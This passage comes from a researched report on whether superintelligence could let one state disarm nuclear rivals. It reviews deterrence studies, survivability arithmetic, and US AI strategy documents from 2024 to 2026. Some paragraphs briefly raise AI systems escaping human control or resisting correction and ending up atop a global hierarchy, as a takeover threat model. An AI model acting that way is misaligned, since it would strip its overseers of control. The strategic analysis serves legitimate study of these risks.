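MIRI's Abecassis objected that even a visible recursion might come too late, because AI could go from automating research to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put this stage at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if it proved shorter. MAIM can work only within a fairly narrow range of takeoff lengths. Rivals cannot respond to a takeoff that lasts days, and over many years they may keep up and have no need to respond. Delaney thinks China would probably have time both to notice and to worry if takeoff lasted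 months to years.

### How likely the standoff is

Delaney split the prediction into three claims and estimated the probability of each. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. He gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives the whole prediction a probability of about 25 per cent.

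His first claim is about what China will expect, which he says is related to whether the premise is true but is a separate question. He lists reasons why China's expectations might differ from the truth. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Even good spies can report only what a laboratory is doing, and it is much harder to predict how its work will affect the balance of power.

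The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and the second and third depend on each other. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to retaliate, they are less likely to act, and if American leaders expect China to act, they may never race openly. Still, the resulting probability is low for a standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues present as the natural state of affairs. It leaves a large chance that China does nothing and some chance that both sides escalate.

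Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage can be confident of winning but might still suffer heavy losses, particularly if a few enemy warheads survived. Such a state might decide to leave China alone and concentrate on getting richer. Chinese leaders could not count on this, so the possibility would do little to calm them during the race.

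Someone who accepts all of this can still favour racing. Wildeford and Delaney describe but do not endorse a strategy in which the United States protects and conceals its AI projects and promises massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call it risky, but say it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory and is not obviously more dangerous than a badly coordinated form of MAIM. The premise alone doesn't settle whether to race, because that also depends on how well sabotage works, how governments respond to threats, and how likely the winner is to keep control.

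Two of the RAND critics later proposed ways to reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommended mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, traced the danger to the expectation that the first state with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They proposed making the AI industry better able to withstand an attack, as the nuclear powers did with their forces, so that a frightened rival would gain less by striking. Hendrycks and colleagues instead wanted AI projects to remain vulnerable, because a rival that can still stop a project has less cause to panic. Which approach is right depends partly on whether a country that came second could still defend itself.

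## Whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power: the studies of 2025 and 2026

Aschenbrenner described several ways superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power, and Hendrycks and colleagues added a few more, but neither showed that these would work against a defender with time to prepare. In 2025 and 2026 several security scholars examined that question. Most concluded that a nuclear power could keep enough weapons to retaliate, although some were much less sure about a very fast takeoff.

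### RAND's wonder weapon

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND testified before a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. The first problem in his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), is that AGI might give the first country to build it a decisive "wonder weapon". The other four are a shift in the balance of power, amateurs who can make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act outside human control, and instability caused by the race to build AGI.

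Mitre's one example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit an enemy's weaknesses so thoroughly that the enemy could not strike back by cyber means. Such a strike would not disarm a nuclear power, whose missiles would still work. Mitre did not estimate how likely a wonder weapon was. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, he urged the government to look for pathways to one and to prepare plans in case China got ahead, which makes sense even if such a weapon is unlikely.

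The second problem he raised also weakens the first. He told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls one camp of expert opinion the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to neutralise every opponent with little harm to itself. The paper takes some of its examples of weapons that would make this possible from the list in the RAND paper behind Mitre's testimony. But Mitre told the Senate only that such a weapon might emerge.

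### What a superintelligence could not do

James Fearon argued systematically against the wonder-weapon scenario in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He thinks the first two of RAND's problems are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more that AGI would help terrorists make biological and chemical weapons.

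Fearon begins by noting that if people in the debate may credit superintelligence with any power that physics allows, they can invent a way around every defence. He points out that if superintelligence did have such powers, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere.

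He therefore looks for limits on what a superintelligence could predict or learn. It cannot foresee the result of a coin toss in a closed room, so a general who chooses between plans by tossing a coin keeps some element of surprise. It cannot reliably predict events that depend on a vast number of small interactions, such as whether a war will turn nuclear. It also cannot learn from tests that nobody can run, and this limit is the most useful to a defender. Randomness matters less than it seems to, because an attacker who can watch a missile launcher all the time does not need to predict where it will go.

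Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion in a Foreign Affairs article on AI and mutual assured destruction. They explained their reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). An attacker could try to destroy every enemy weapon at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also cut the links between enemy leaders and their weapons, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched in return.

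### Finding submarines

To remove the threat from submarines, an attacker has to find every one on patrol and sink them all at nearly the same time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could mean losing the war in any meaningful sense.

Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mostly on sound to find submarines. But submarines make very little noise, and growing commercial shipping is making the sea louder. Nuclear submarines can be so hard to hear that they sometimes collide. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then patrol continuously.

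Winter-Levy doubts this would expose a whole fleet. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. A rival could sabotage sensors in waters it controls, jam their signals, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

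The Cold War offers some evidence for the other side. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says the Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all. But the episode shows that a defender can fall behind for years, particularly if geography forces its submarines through narrow waters.

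Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines could ever no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy ship could follow. This would protect the submarines from ships and underwater drones, but satellites might still find them, since a lake is much easier to search than an ocean.

### Finding mobile launchers

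Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. AI seems better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. According to 80,000 Hours' guests, the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an AI to recognise them.

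Finding a truck isn't enough, because it can move while the missile is on its way. A launcher that drives at speed *v* for a time *t* could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

*π × (v × t)²*

At 60 kilometres an hour, the truck could be anywhere within an area of about 310 square kilometres after ten minutes, and about 2,800 after thirty. In most published models, the attacker covers this area with nuclear explosions, so a larger area requires more warheads. AI that spotted the truck sooner would shrink the area, while a 50% increase in the truck's speed would more than double it.

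A country hiding its missile trucks has other cheap options. It can build decoys, cover long stretches of road with netting and move the trucks at night, and in a crisis it could blind the satellites with anti-satellite weapons. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that most of this doesn't require advanced AI. Real roads help the attacker because trucks can't drive in every direction, and a missile that could be redirected in flight would help even more. But the attacker has to find every truck within minutes or hours while also dealing with the submarines.

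### Stopping missiles in flight

A missile defence has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and destroy the warheads, all in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

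AI could predict trajectories better, help design lighter interceptors and recognise decoys. But it needs data from foreign missile tests to learn what decoys look like, and a rival that knows it is being watched can make its tests misleading. Decoys also cost much less than interceptors.

Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Fearon points to Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia developed partly because it feared American missile defences. He adds that a country facing a perfect shield could smuggle small bombs into the other's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. This might preserve deterrence, but it would be very risky. War could follow if the target found one of the bombs, and unauthorised people might get hold of a bomb hidden for years.

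### Attacking command systems

An attacker might prevent anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons rather than attack the weapons themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that autonomous weapons could knock out an enemy's command centres very quickly. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect the command system, and the hardest to assess.

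Nuclear powers protect these networks more carefully than almost anything else. The American network has more than 150 separate systems. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, and finding one would help an attacker little because it might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Fearon expects governments to isolate their systems more strictly from outside networks as the threat grows, and to rely more on printed tables of random codes. The political scientist Alex Weisiger notes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), an article for Perry World House, that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try.

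An attacker would also have to stay hidden inside the network until it attacked, and discovery might start a war. It could not test its software on the real system, so it would have to build a model to test it on, using whatever it knew about some of the world's most secret equipment.

Even if the attack worked, it would probably only delay retaliation, and the attacker would have to use that time to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if the country no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to bring about retaliation if its leaders died. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that automatic systems of this kind make deterrence more secure, and notes that very few scholars recommend them. The main danger is that such a system could act on a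 false alarm, as one might have in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a mistake.

### Mass drones

Ukraine carried out something like Aschenbrenner's drone sabotage on a small scale in June 2025, when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. Fearon mentions the raid as evidence that a country could also smuggle in nuclear weapons, but it is at least as good an example of how an attacker might damage a nuclear force without them.

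The raid worked against aircraft parked in the open. Small drones could not reach a submarine on patrol and would struggle to damage a missile under a heavy concrete lid. They might do better against mobile launchers, if they could find them and had the range to reach them.

Weisiger expects drone swarms to be powerful on the battlefield but thinks defenders would adapt, as both sides have in Ukraine with jamming and simple nets. Drones would also wear out or get shot down, so the attacker's success would depend on how fast its factories could replace them. Production speed would matter less in a surprise attack lasting an hour than in a long conventional war, because a country could stockpile drones in advance. But it would have to hide millions of them near their targets without anyone finding even a few.

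### How many warheads survive

Simple arithmetic shows how reliable a disarming strike has to be. Suppose an attacker destroys each of *n* warheads with probability *p*, and that success against one has no effect on success against another. On average *n* × (1 − *p*) warheads survive, and the chance that none does is

*pⁿ*

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of a country's 100 warheads, one survives on average, and the chance that all are destroyed is only 37 per cent. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in mid-2024 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

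| Warheads | Chance none survives if *p* is 99% | If *p* is 99.9% | If *p* is 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

An attack that was 99 per cent reliable against each of 600 warheads would leave six on average and would almost never destroy them all. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 600, the attacker would need a failure rate below two in 10,000. No military can demonstrate such reliability without full-scale tests.

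Missile defence makes the attacker's task easier. If interceptors stopped 90 per cent of the warheads that survived a 99 per cent reliable strike, only one in 1,000 of the original warheads would get through, as in the middle column. An attacker facing 600 warheads would then have slightly better than even odds of escaping nuclear retaliation.

The assumption of independence matters even more, because a weakness shared by the whole arsenal favours the attacker. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and all the warheads in the arsenal may depend on the same command system. If an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying or disabling all 600 warheads and a 1 per cent chance of failing completely, six still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.2 per cent under independence to 99 per cent.

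If *c* is the chance that a cyberattack silences the command system for long enough to finish off the weapons, the chance of escaping retaliation becomes

*c + (1 − c) × pⁿ*

With *c* at 50 per cent and *p* at 99 per cent, this gives about 50 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the cyberattack, which explains why people who doubt that anyone will ever find every submarine still worry about command systems. Separate networks, paper codes and letters of last resort help the defender by making its weapons less dependent on one another.

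Shared failures can also ruin the attacker. If the defender notices the preparations and launches on warning, it fires most of its arsenal at once. Suppose an attack has a 99 per cent chance of complete success and a 1 per cent chance of complete failure. Failure would expose the attacker to all 600 warheads, and its government would have to trust the 99 per cent figure without having tested it.

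### How much damage a government would accept

Winter-Levy described two schools of thought on how many surviving warheads are too many, a question the arithmetic doesn't settle. Most academics hold that if a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that stopping the other nine-tenths would hardly matter. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

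Supporters of damage limitation could find AI valuable long before it made a perfect strike possible. It might reduce the number of warheads expected to hit the United States from hundreds to six, which might make American threats more believable. That would be an advantage in a crisis, but it falls far short of the ability to dominate China with acceptable losses.

Fearon thinks a leader would be unlikely to plan such an attack in peacetime, because few political aims would be worth the risk. He sees more danger in a severe crisis in which each side came to fear that the other was about to strike first. A government that expected nuclear war within hours might well attack first if that meant facing six incoming warheads instead of 600.

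### The argument from cost

The most detailed defence of the disarmament link is Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale's definition of a decisive advantage includes the will to use it. He says an attacker must get past launch on warning, find the submarines, find the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop the surviving missiles and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that these tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

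He proposes large constellations of satellites to find submarines. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Lasers, he says, can detect even a stationary one to a depth of 200 metres, though only in clear weather. A submarine lying still under cloud would escape both, so underwater drones would have to follow submarines once the satellites had found them. To stop surviving missiles, he would keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States abandoned after the Cold War because of its cost.

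He compares what each side must spend. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the rival can no longer restore its deterrent by building more missiles.

The example depends on a larger saving than he predicts. It cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only bring the cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could then regain the cost advantage with cheap decoys.

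Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. At two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale partly answers this objection by noting that bought-in parts are also expensive because of research and overheads. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Robots could reduce costs further, but he deliberately leaves them out.

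His argument also depends on the rival's costs staying high for years while the attacker builds its satellites and interceptors. If China were only months behind in AI, it would soon make similar savings and could spend them on missiles, decoys and anti-satellite weapons.

President Eisenhower rejected a preventive war in the 1950s, saying that there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Pimpale offers an original answer to this nuclear taboo. He argues that accurate modern missiles could use much smaller warheads and produce little fallout, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This is plausible for silos, whose positions are known. A strike on mobile launchers would require nearly perfect tracking, because a few small bombs could not cover hundreds of square kilometres.

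### Whether the defender has time

Both sides of the debate agree that a defender can respond to almost any single threat if it has enough time. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantage faster than other countries can adapt. If it does, he expects "windows of vulnerability" during which an arsenal is unusually exposed.

Some changes to a nuclear arsenal take years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of the new American Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. It still concludes that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race. A country can also take some precautions within days, such as sending more submarines to sea, dispersing its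 launchers or preparing to launch on warning, but these make accidents and mistaken launches more likely.

The attacker would also need time to build its hardware, and a rival would notice millions of underwater sensors or thousands of interceptors long before they were ready. Winter-Levy sees more danger in software that draws better conclusions from data a country already collects, because its rivals might not know that anything had changed. This is the strongest argument that a short lead could matter. But software cannot extract a submarine's position from data that doesn't contain it, and the attacker would still need enough accurate weapons in the right places.

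People would slow the attacker as well. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI was completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to trust that the AI had not mistaken decoys for real weapons, and then order an attack that nobody had rehearsed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a takeoff lasting weeks or months could change their conclusion, and want governments to prepare for one even if it is improbable.

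Fearon sounds more certain, stating outright that AGI will not end the nuclear revolution, but his arguments show only that an attacker is unlikely to have much confidence in a disarming strike. Several of his countermeasures, such as moving submarines to lakes or weapons into orbit, would take years, which a defender might not have in a fast takeoff.

### What a victor could do with the advantage

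An attacker who overcame all these difficulties would still have to turn military power into political control. Weisiger cites Iraq and, like one of Kokotajlo's critics, Afghanistan as places where American military strength did not bring political control. He doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would settle ordinary international disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. He also does not expect AI to win people over with perfect propaganda, since people who suspected that a machine was writing the enemy's messages might resist more stubbornly.

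Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but can rarely make its government do anything it strongly opposes. Fearon explains this by comparing a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weak country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one, whereas the stronger side usually won conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons.

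If one side loses its weapons, the auction ends, and Afghanistan and Iraq are then relevant to only some of the victor's possible aims. Governing a billion hostile people would be extremely hard, but preventing them from building advanced AI would be easier, because the victor could keep destroying chip factories and data centres without occupying the country. That would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage under Pimpale's definition. Bostrom's definition requires complete domination, so the victor would also need some means of ruling, perhaps the AI surveillance that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The political objection is therefore stronger against Bostrom's version of the premise than against Pimpale's, which matters most in a race.

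### Acting before anyone knows

Some recent work reasons from the premise without relying on any particular weapon. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race mathematically and finds that the prospect of a greater catastrophe does not make a country more reluctant to deploy AGI. In the model, the country that comes second can expect almost nothing, because AGI that obeys the leader brings "absolute domination". Waiting does not reduce the danger either, because the rival may deploy its own system. If the loser could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, coming second would be much less disastrous, and waiting would be more attractive.

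Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) argue that a race would be dangerous even if Fearon is right. They describe three risks: the United States might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. They write that a successful superintelligence project could replace the present system of independent states with a hierarchy, but that the AI itself might be at the top if it escaped control.

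Rendall and colleagues base their argument about war more on uncertainty than on submarines. Governments can count planes and missiles, but existing tests measure AI capability poorly. Two countries might therefore both enter a confrontation expecting to win, and one might already have suffered an undetected cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They recommend that the United States improve AI safety, both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race.

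RAND's later work also starts from what leaders expect. Karl Mueller wrote in the 2025 collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI would matter more for stability than its real effects. He thought China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, then copy the technology and use it better. In April 2026 he and David Frelinger proposed the "Rideout" strategy, which includes building an AI industry that can survive attack and developing US defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons rivals produce. They say the strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

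Rideout makes the most sense if a country that comes second can still defend itself. Fearon argues that it can, in which case spending on Rideout would mainly provide reassurance. If Pimpale is right, the strategy could fail against a rival with a large and lasting lead in AI, though better defences would still delay that rival.

In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treated how a US project might use advanced AI to achieve a decisive strategic advantage as an open question, one of about 400 it listed for research. It also included turning a lead in AI into such an advantage among the difficult challenges the project would face.

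The first part of Pimpale's essay series names eight possible routes: a counterforce strike, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, control of industry, manipulation of people, cyberweapons, nanotechnology, and inventions nobody has imagined. For each, he plans to ask how plausible it is, how mature the technology is, who could use it, what materials it needs, how long it would take, and how others could stop it.

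He expects superintelligence to first produce weapons people can already foresee, because those should be the easiest to build. His example is H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Wells was less accurate about their effect on politics. In the novel, a nuclear war leads the survivors to set up a world government.

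## What US government strategy says and does, 2025 to 2026

US officials often wrote about dominance in AI after 2024, but in their main published strategies they did not claim that AI would let the country disarm a nuclear rival. They mostly argued that a lead would make the United States richer and its armed forces stronger. Presidents Biden and Trump both provided for classified annexes to their memoranda on AI and national security, so officials may hold views they have not published. The government's actions on chips, companies and secrets are therefore also evidence of what they believe.

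### Biden's memorandum

Biden signed the first US national-security strategy for AI on 24 October 2024, less than four weeks before the Commission asked for a Manhattan Project. The strategy, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it acted too slowly. The administration wanted to keep a lead in the basic capabilities AI depends on, because this would help the security agencies, increase economic growth and prevent strategic surprise.

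The memorandum does use the word "decisive", but in official writing a decisive edge can mean no more than one that wins battles. Biden's officials wrote that earlier generations had sought "a decisive edge" by pioneering radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion. All three helped American forces fight, but none removed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate.

The officials also thought the lead was fragile and that competitors might soon spend more on AI research than American companies could match without government help. They proposed building more data centres, admitting more foreign experts and protecting AI companies from spies. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said the "application" of AI would define the future, emphasizing the need to use the technology well. All of this fits the claim that a lead is useful and that losing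 it would be harmful.

### Dominance as market share

The Trump administration used stronger language. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), three senior officials wrote that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance.

The officials' reason was mainly commercial. They wrote that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They wanted allies to build on an American ecosystem of chips, models and applications. This resembles the dominance of a company whose software everyone uses. It brings money and influence, but it doesn't prevent countries that depend on American software from keeping nuclear missiles.

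America's AI Action Plan compares the AI race with the space race. The United States put people on the Moon first, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing through the 1970s. If winning the AI race is like winning the space race, rivals would still be able to defend themselves afterward.

Two of the plan's policies are hard to reconcile with a belief in a decisive advantage. First, the officials encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, hoping these would become global standards, although the Chinese armed forces can use them as easily as anyone else. Second, they wrote that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI was slow adoption by large organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of good models. Someone who expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest would worry much less about how quickly hospitals and other large organisations adopted AI.

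David Sacks, one of the three officials and then Trump's adviser on AI, helped to write the policy but publicly rejected the speed and lead links in the premise. In August 2025 he wrote on X that some people had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model improved itself and left all others behind. He said the opposite was happening, because the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance. AI progress since then has made his observation less useful as a forecast.

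In November 2025 Trump signed an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Commission's recommendation also invoked the Manhattan Project, but the order has little else in common with it. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train AI models on them, and use the results to speed up research in fields like energy, materials and biotechnology. It did not set AGI as the goal or put the government in charge of the leading companies' work. Its stated rationale was that AI would make science more productive, which is a reason to seek a general lead.

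### Military superiority

In the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), also from November, the administration criticised earlier American leaders for seeking permanent domination of the entire world, a goal it called undesirable and impossible. It wrote that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself", though it did want to stop anyone else from dominating.

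The military goals in the strategy are also more limited than the ambition the administration disclaimed. The administration wanted the strongest and most advanced armed forces in the world, able to win wars quickly. In Asia, it wanted to restore a military balance that favoured the United States and its allies. It listed AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the fields that "will decide the future of military power", without explaining how. A government can still pursue an ambition it has disclaimed, and Chinese readers may not have found the disclaimer reassuring.

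Taken literally, one sentence in the strategy sets a much more ambitious goal, that no adversary "should be able to hold America at risk". In nuclear strategy, holding something at risk means being able to destroy it, and both Russia and China can destroy American cities. But the sentence ends a passage about infrastructure and natural disasters, and the administration linked protecting the country to the Golden Dome missile defence, not to superintelligence.

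In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (January 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to make the newest commercial models available to its staff within 30 days of their public release. He argued that military AI would remain a race for the foreseeable future and that the side that adopted it faster would win. He judged that moving too slowly was riskier than using systems that did not do exactly what people intended. He was probably thinking of tools for jobs like planning deliveries, where that judgment may be sensible, because it would be reckless to apply it to a system that could defeat a superpower.

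In the defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI systems more advanced than any in use, including possible AGI. The committee was to study how such systems might develop, what rivals were doing and how the armed forces should adopt and control them. Congress treated AGI as a serious possibility, but it did not say that the first country to build it would dominate. The act also provided for far less than the crash programme the Commission had wanted.

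### "A decisive and enduring AI advantage"

Trump came closest to the language of decisive strategic advantage on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum, he promised to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". "Decisive" suggests that the advantage would settle a conflict, and "enduring" suggests that rivals would not catch up.

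He gave no reason to expect either. Most of the memorandum concerns buying AI, training people to use it and making sure it works. For example, Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to speed up their purchasing, so that their staff would no longer have worse models than the public. An agency with worse models than the public is far from being able to turn a lead in AI into new weapons. In this context, the phrase most naturally means that American forces should always have better AI than their opponents.

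In the memorandum, Trump also ordered the agencies to ensure that no company could disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depended on. He told them to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly violated his policies, though they could grant exceptions of up to a year. He required AI systems to be steerable and controllable. These are reasonable precautions against an unreliable supplier or a faulty product, but they are not a plan for controlling a superintelligence that resists correction, a problem a state would have to solve before it could benefit from a decisive advantage.

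### Breakthroughs and the nuclear triad

The administration addressed AGI most directly that August, in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which says that approaching or achieving AGI "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". The administration listed AI, biotechnology and quantum technology among the technologies that might transform security, and acknowledged that both the effects and the timing were uncertain. It wanted to lead in all three to reduce the risk that a breakthrough would surprise the country.

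That is an argument for insurance, and it holds even if the chance of a decisive breakthrough is small. It would justify spending money on research, but not running a large risk of war to be first.

The administration also set a lower goal for military AI than for some other fields. It wanted "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomy. If it had expected AI to defeat every other weapon, it would presumably have set the higher goal for AI.

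The same strategy contains the closest thing to an official view on whether a rival could disarm a nuclear power. To explain the value of having more than one way to do a job, the administration cited America's nuclear submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, and wrote that "no single breakthrough defeats all three". The logic is the same as in the arithmetic of surviving warheads. If a rival had a 50 per cent chance of defeating each force, and those chances were independent, it would have a 12.5 per cent chance of defeating all three.

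Russia and China also have all three kinds of force, although China's bombers and submarines are weaker than America's. If the argument is sound, it applies to them as well, and an American breakthrough would not easily disarm them. The weak point is again the assumption that the forces are independent, since they share a command system and superintelligence might produce several breakthroughs at once. The administration did not discuss either possibility and offered the example as a lesson in good design, so the sentence is better evidence of what officials assume than of careful study.

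| Document | Claim that its words support | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI memorandum, October 2024 | General lead | Competitors could catch up, and losing the lead would harm security |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | General lead | The largest ecosystem sets standards and brings economic and military benefits |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | General lead | AI makes research more productive |
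| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | Military superiority, with world domination rejected | Strength deters war |
| Defence authorization act, December 2025 | None, since it asks for a study | Not applicable |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Military superiority | The side that adopts AI faster wins |
| Trump's AI memorandum, June 2026 | Military superiority, in words that could mean more | None |
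| Science and technology strategy, August 2026 | Military superiority, with AGI as an uncertain possibility | Leading reduces the risk of surprise |

### What a believer would do

If a government were convinced that the first country with superintelligence could disarm all the others, it would guard its best models as closely as its warhead designs. It would take charge of the companies building them, or at least be able to stop them. It would also refuse to sell advanced chips to its main rival, and prepare to stop a rival's project and protect its own from attack.

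The US government did some of this in 2025 and 2026, mostly by asking for cooperation. In his June memorandum, Trump told the security agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their best AI. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, test the companies' defences and help secure their data centres. They were also told to help companies defend against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A company could decline if it thought the measures were too expensive.

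Three weeks earlier, Mahmood (2026) had argued in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that no major AI company was secure enough to stop a capable foreign government from stealing its models. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and supports the goal of AI dominance. If he is right, Chinese spies could still steal the most valuable American models while the government was promising an enduring advantage.

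The government took a similar approach to new models. An executive order Trump signed on 2 June lets developers choose to share certain models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Thirty days is enough time to test whether a model is good at hacking, but not to take over a project. A company could also use its model internally for months before the period began.

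In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) described the June directives as a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which companies had operated relatively freely. Analysts at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the administration had kept its preference for innovation and light regulation. The two readings are compatible because a voluntary scheme gives the government more information without giving it much control.

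This approach has good explanations unrelated to superintelligence. Many officials dislike regulation and think it would slow American companies down. The government also depends on those companies for its own AI and has few people who could run a frontier project. Even someone who believed superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage might prefer private competition to a single national programme, expecting it to produce results faster. Voluntary schemes are therefore only weak evidence that officials don't believe this.

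### Chips for China

The decision on chips is harder to explain. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 was several times as powerful as the chip Nvidia had previously designed for the Chinese market. It was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which remained banned. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. It capped sales at half the volume sold to American customers and required buyers not to use the chips for military purposes.

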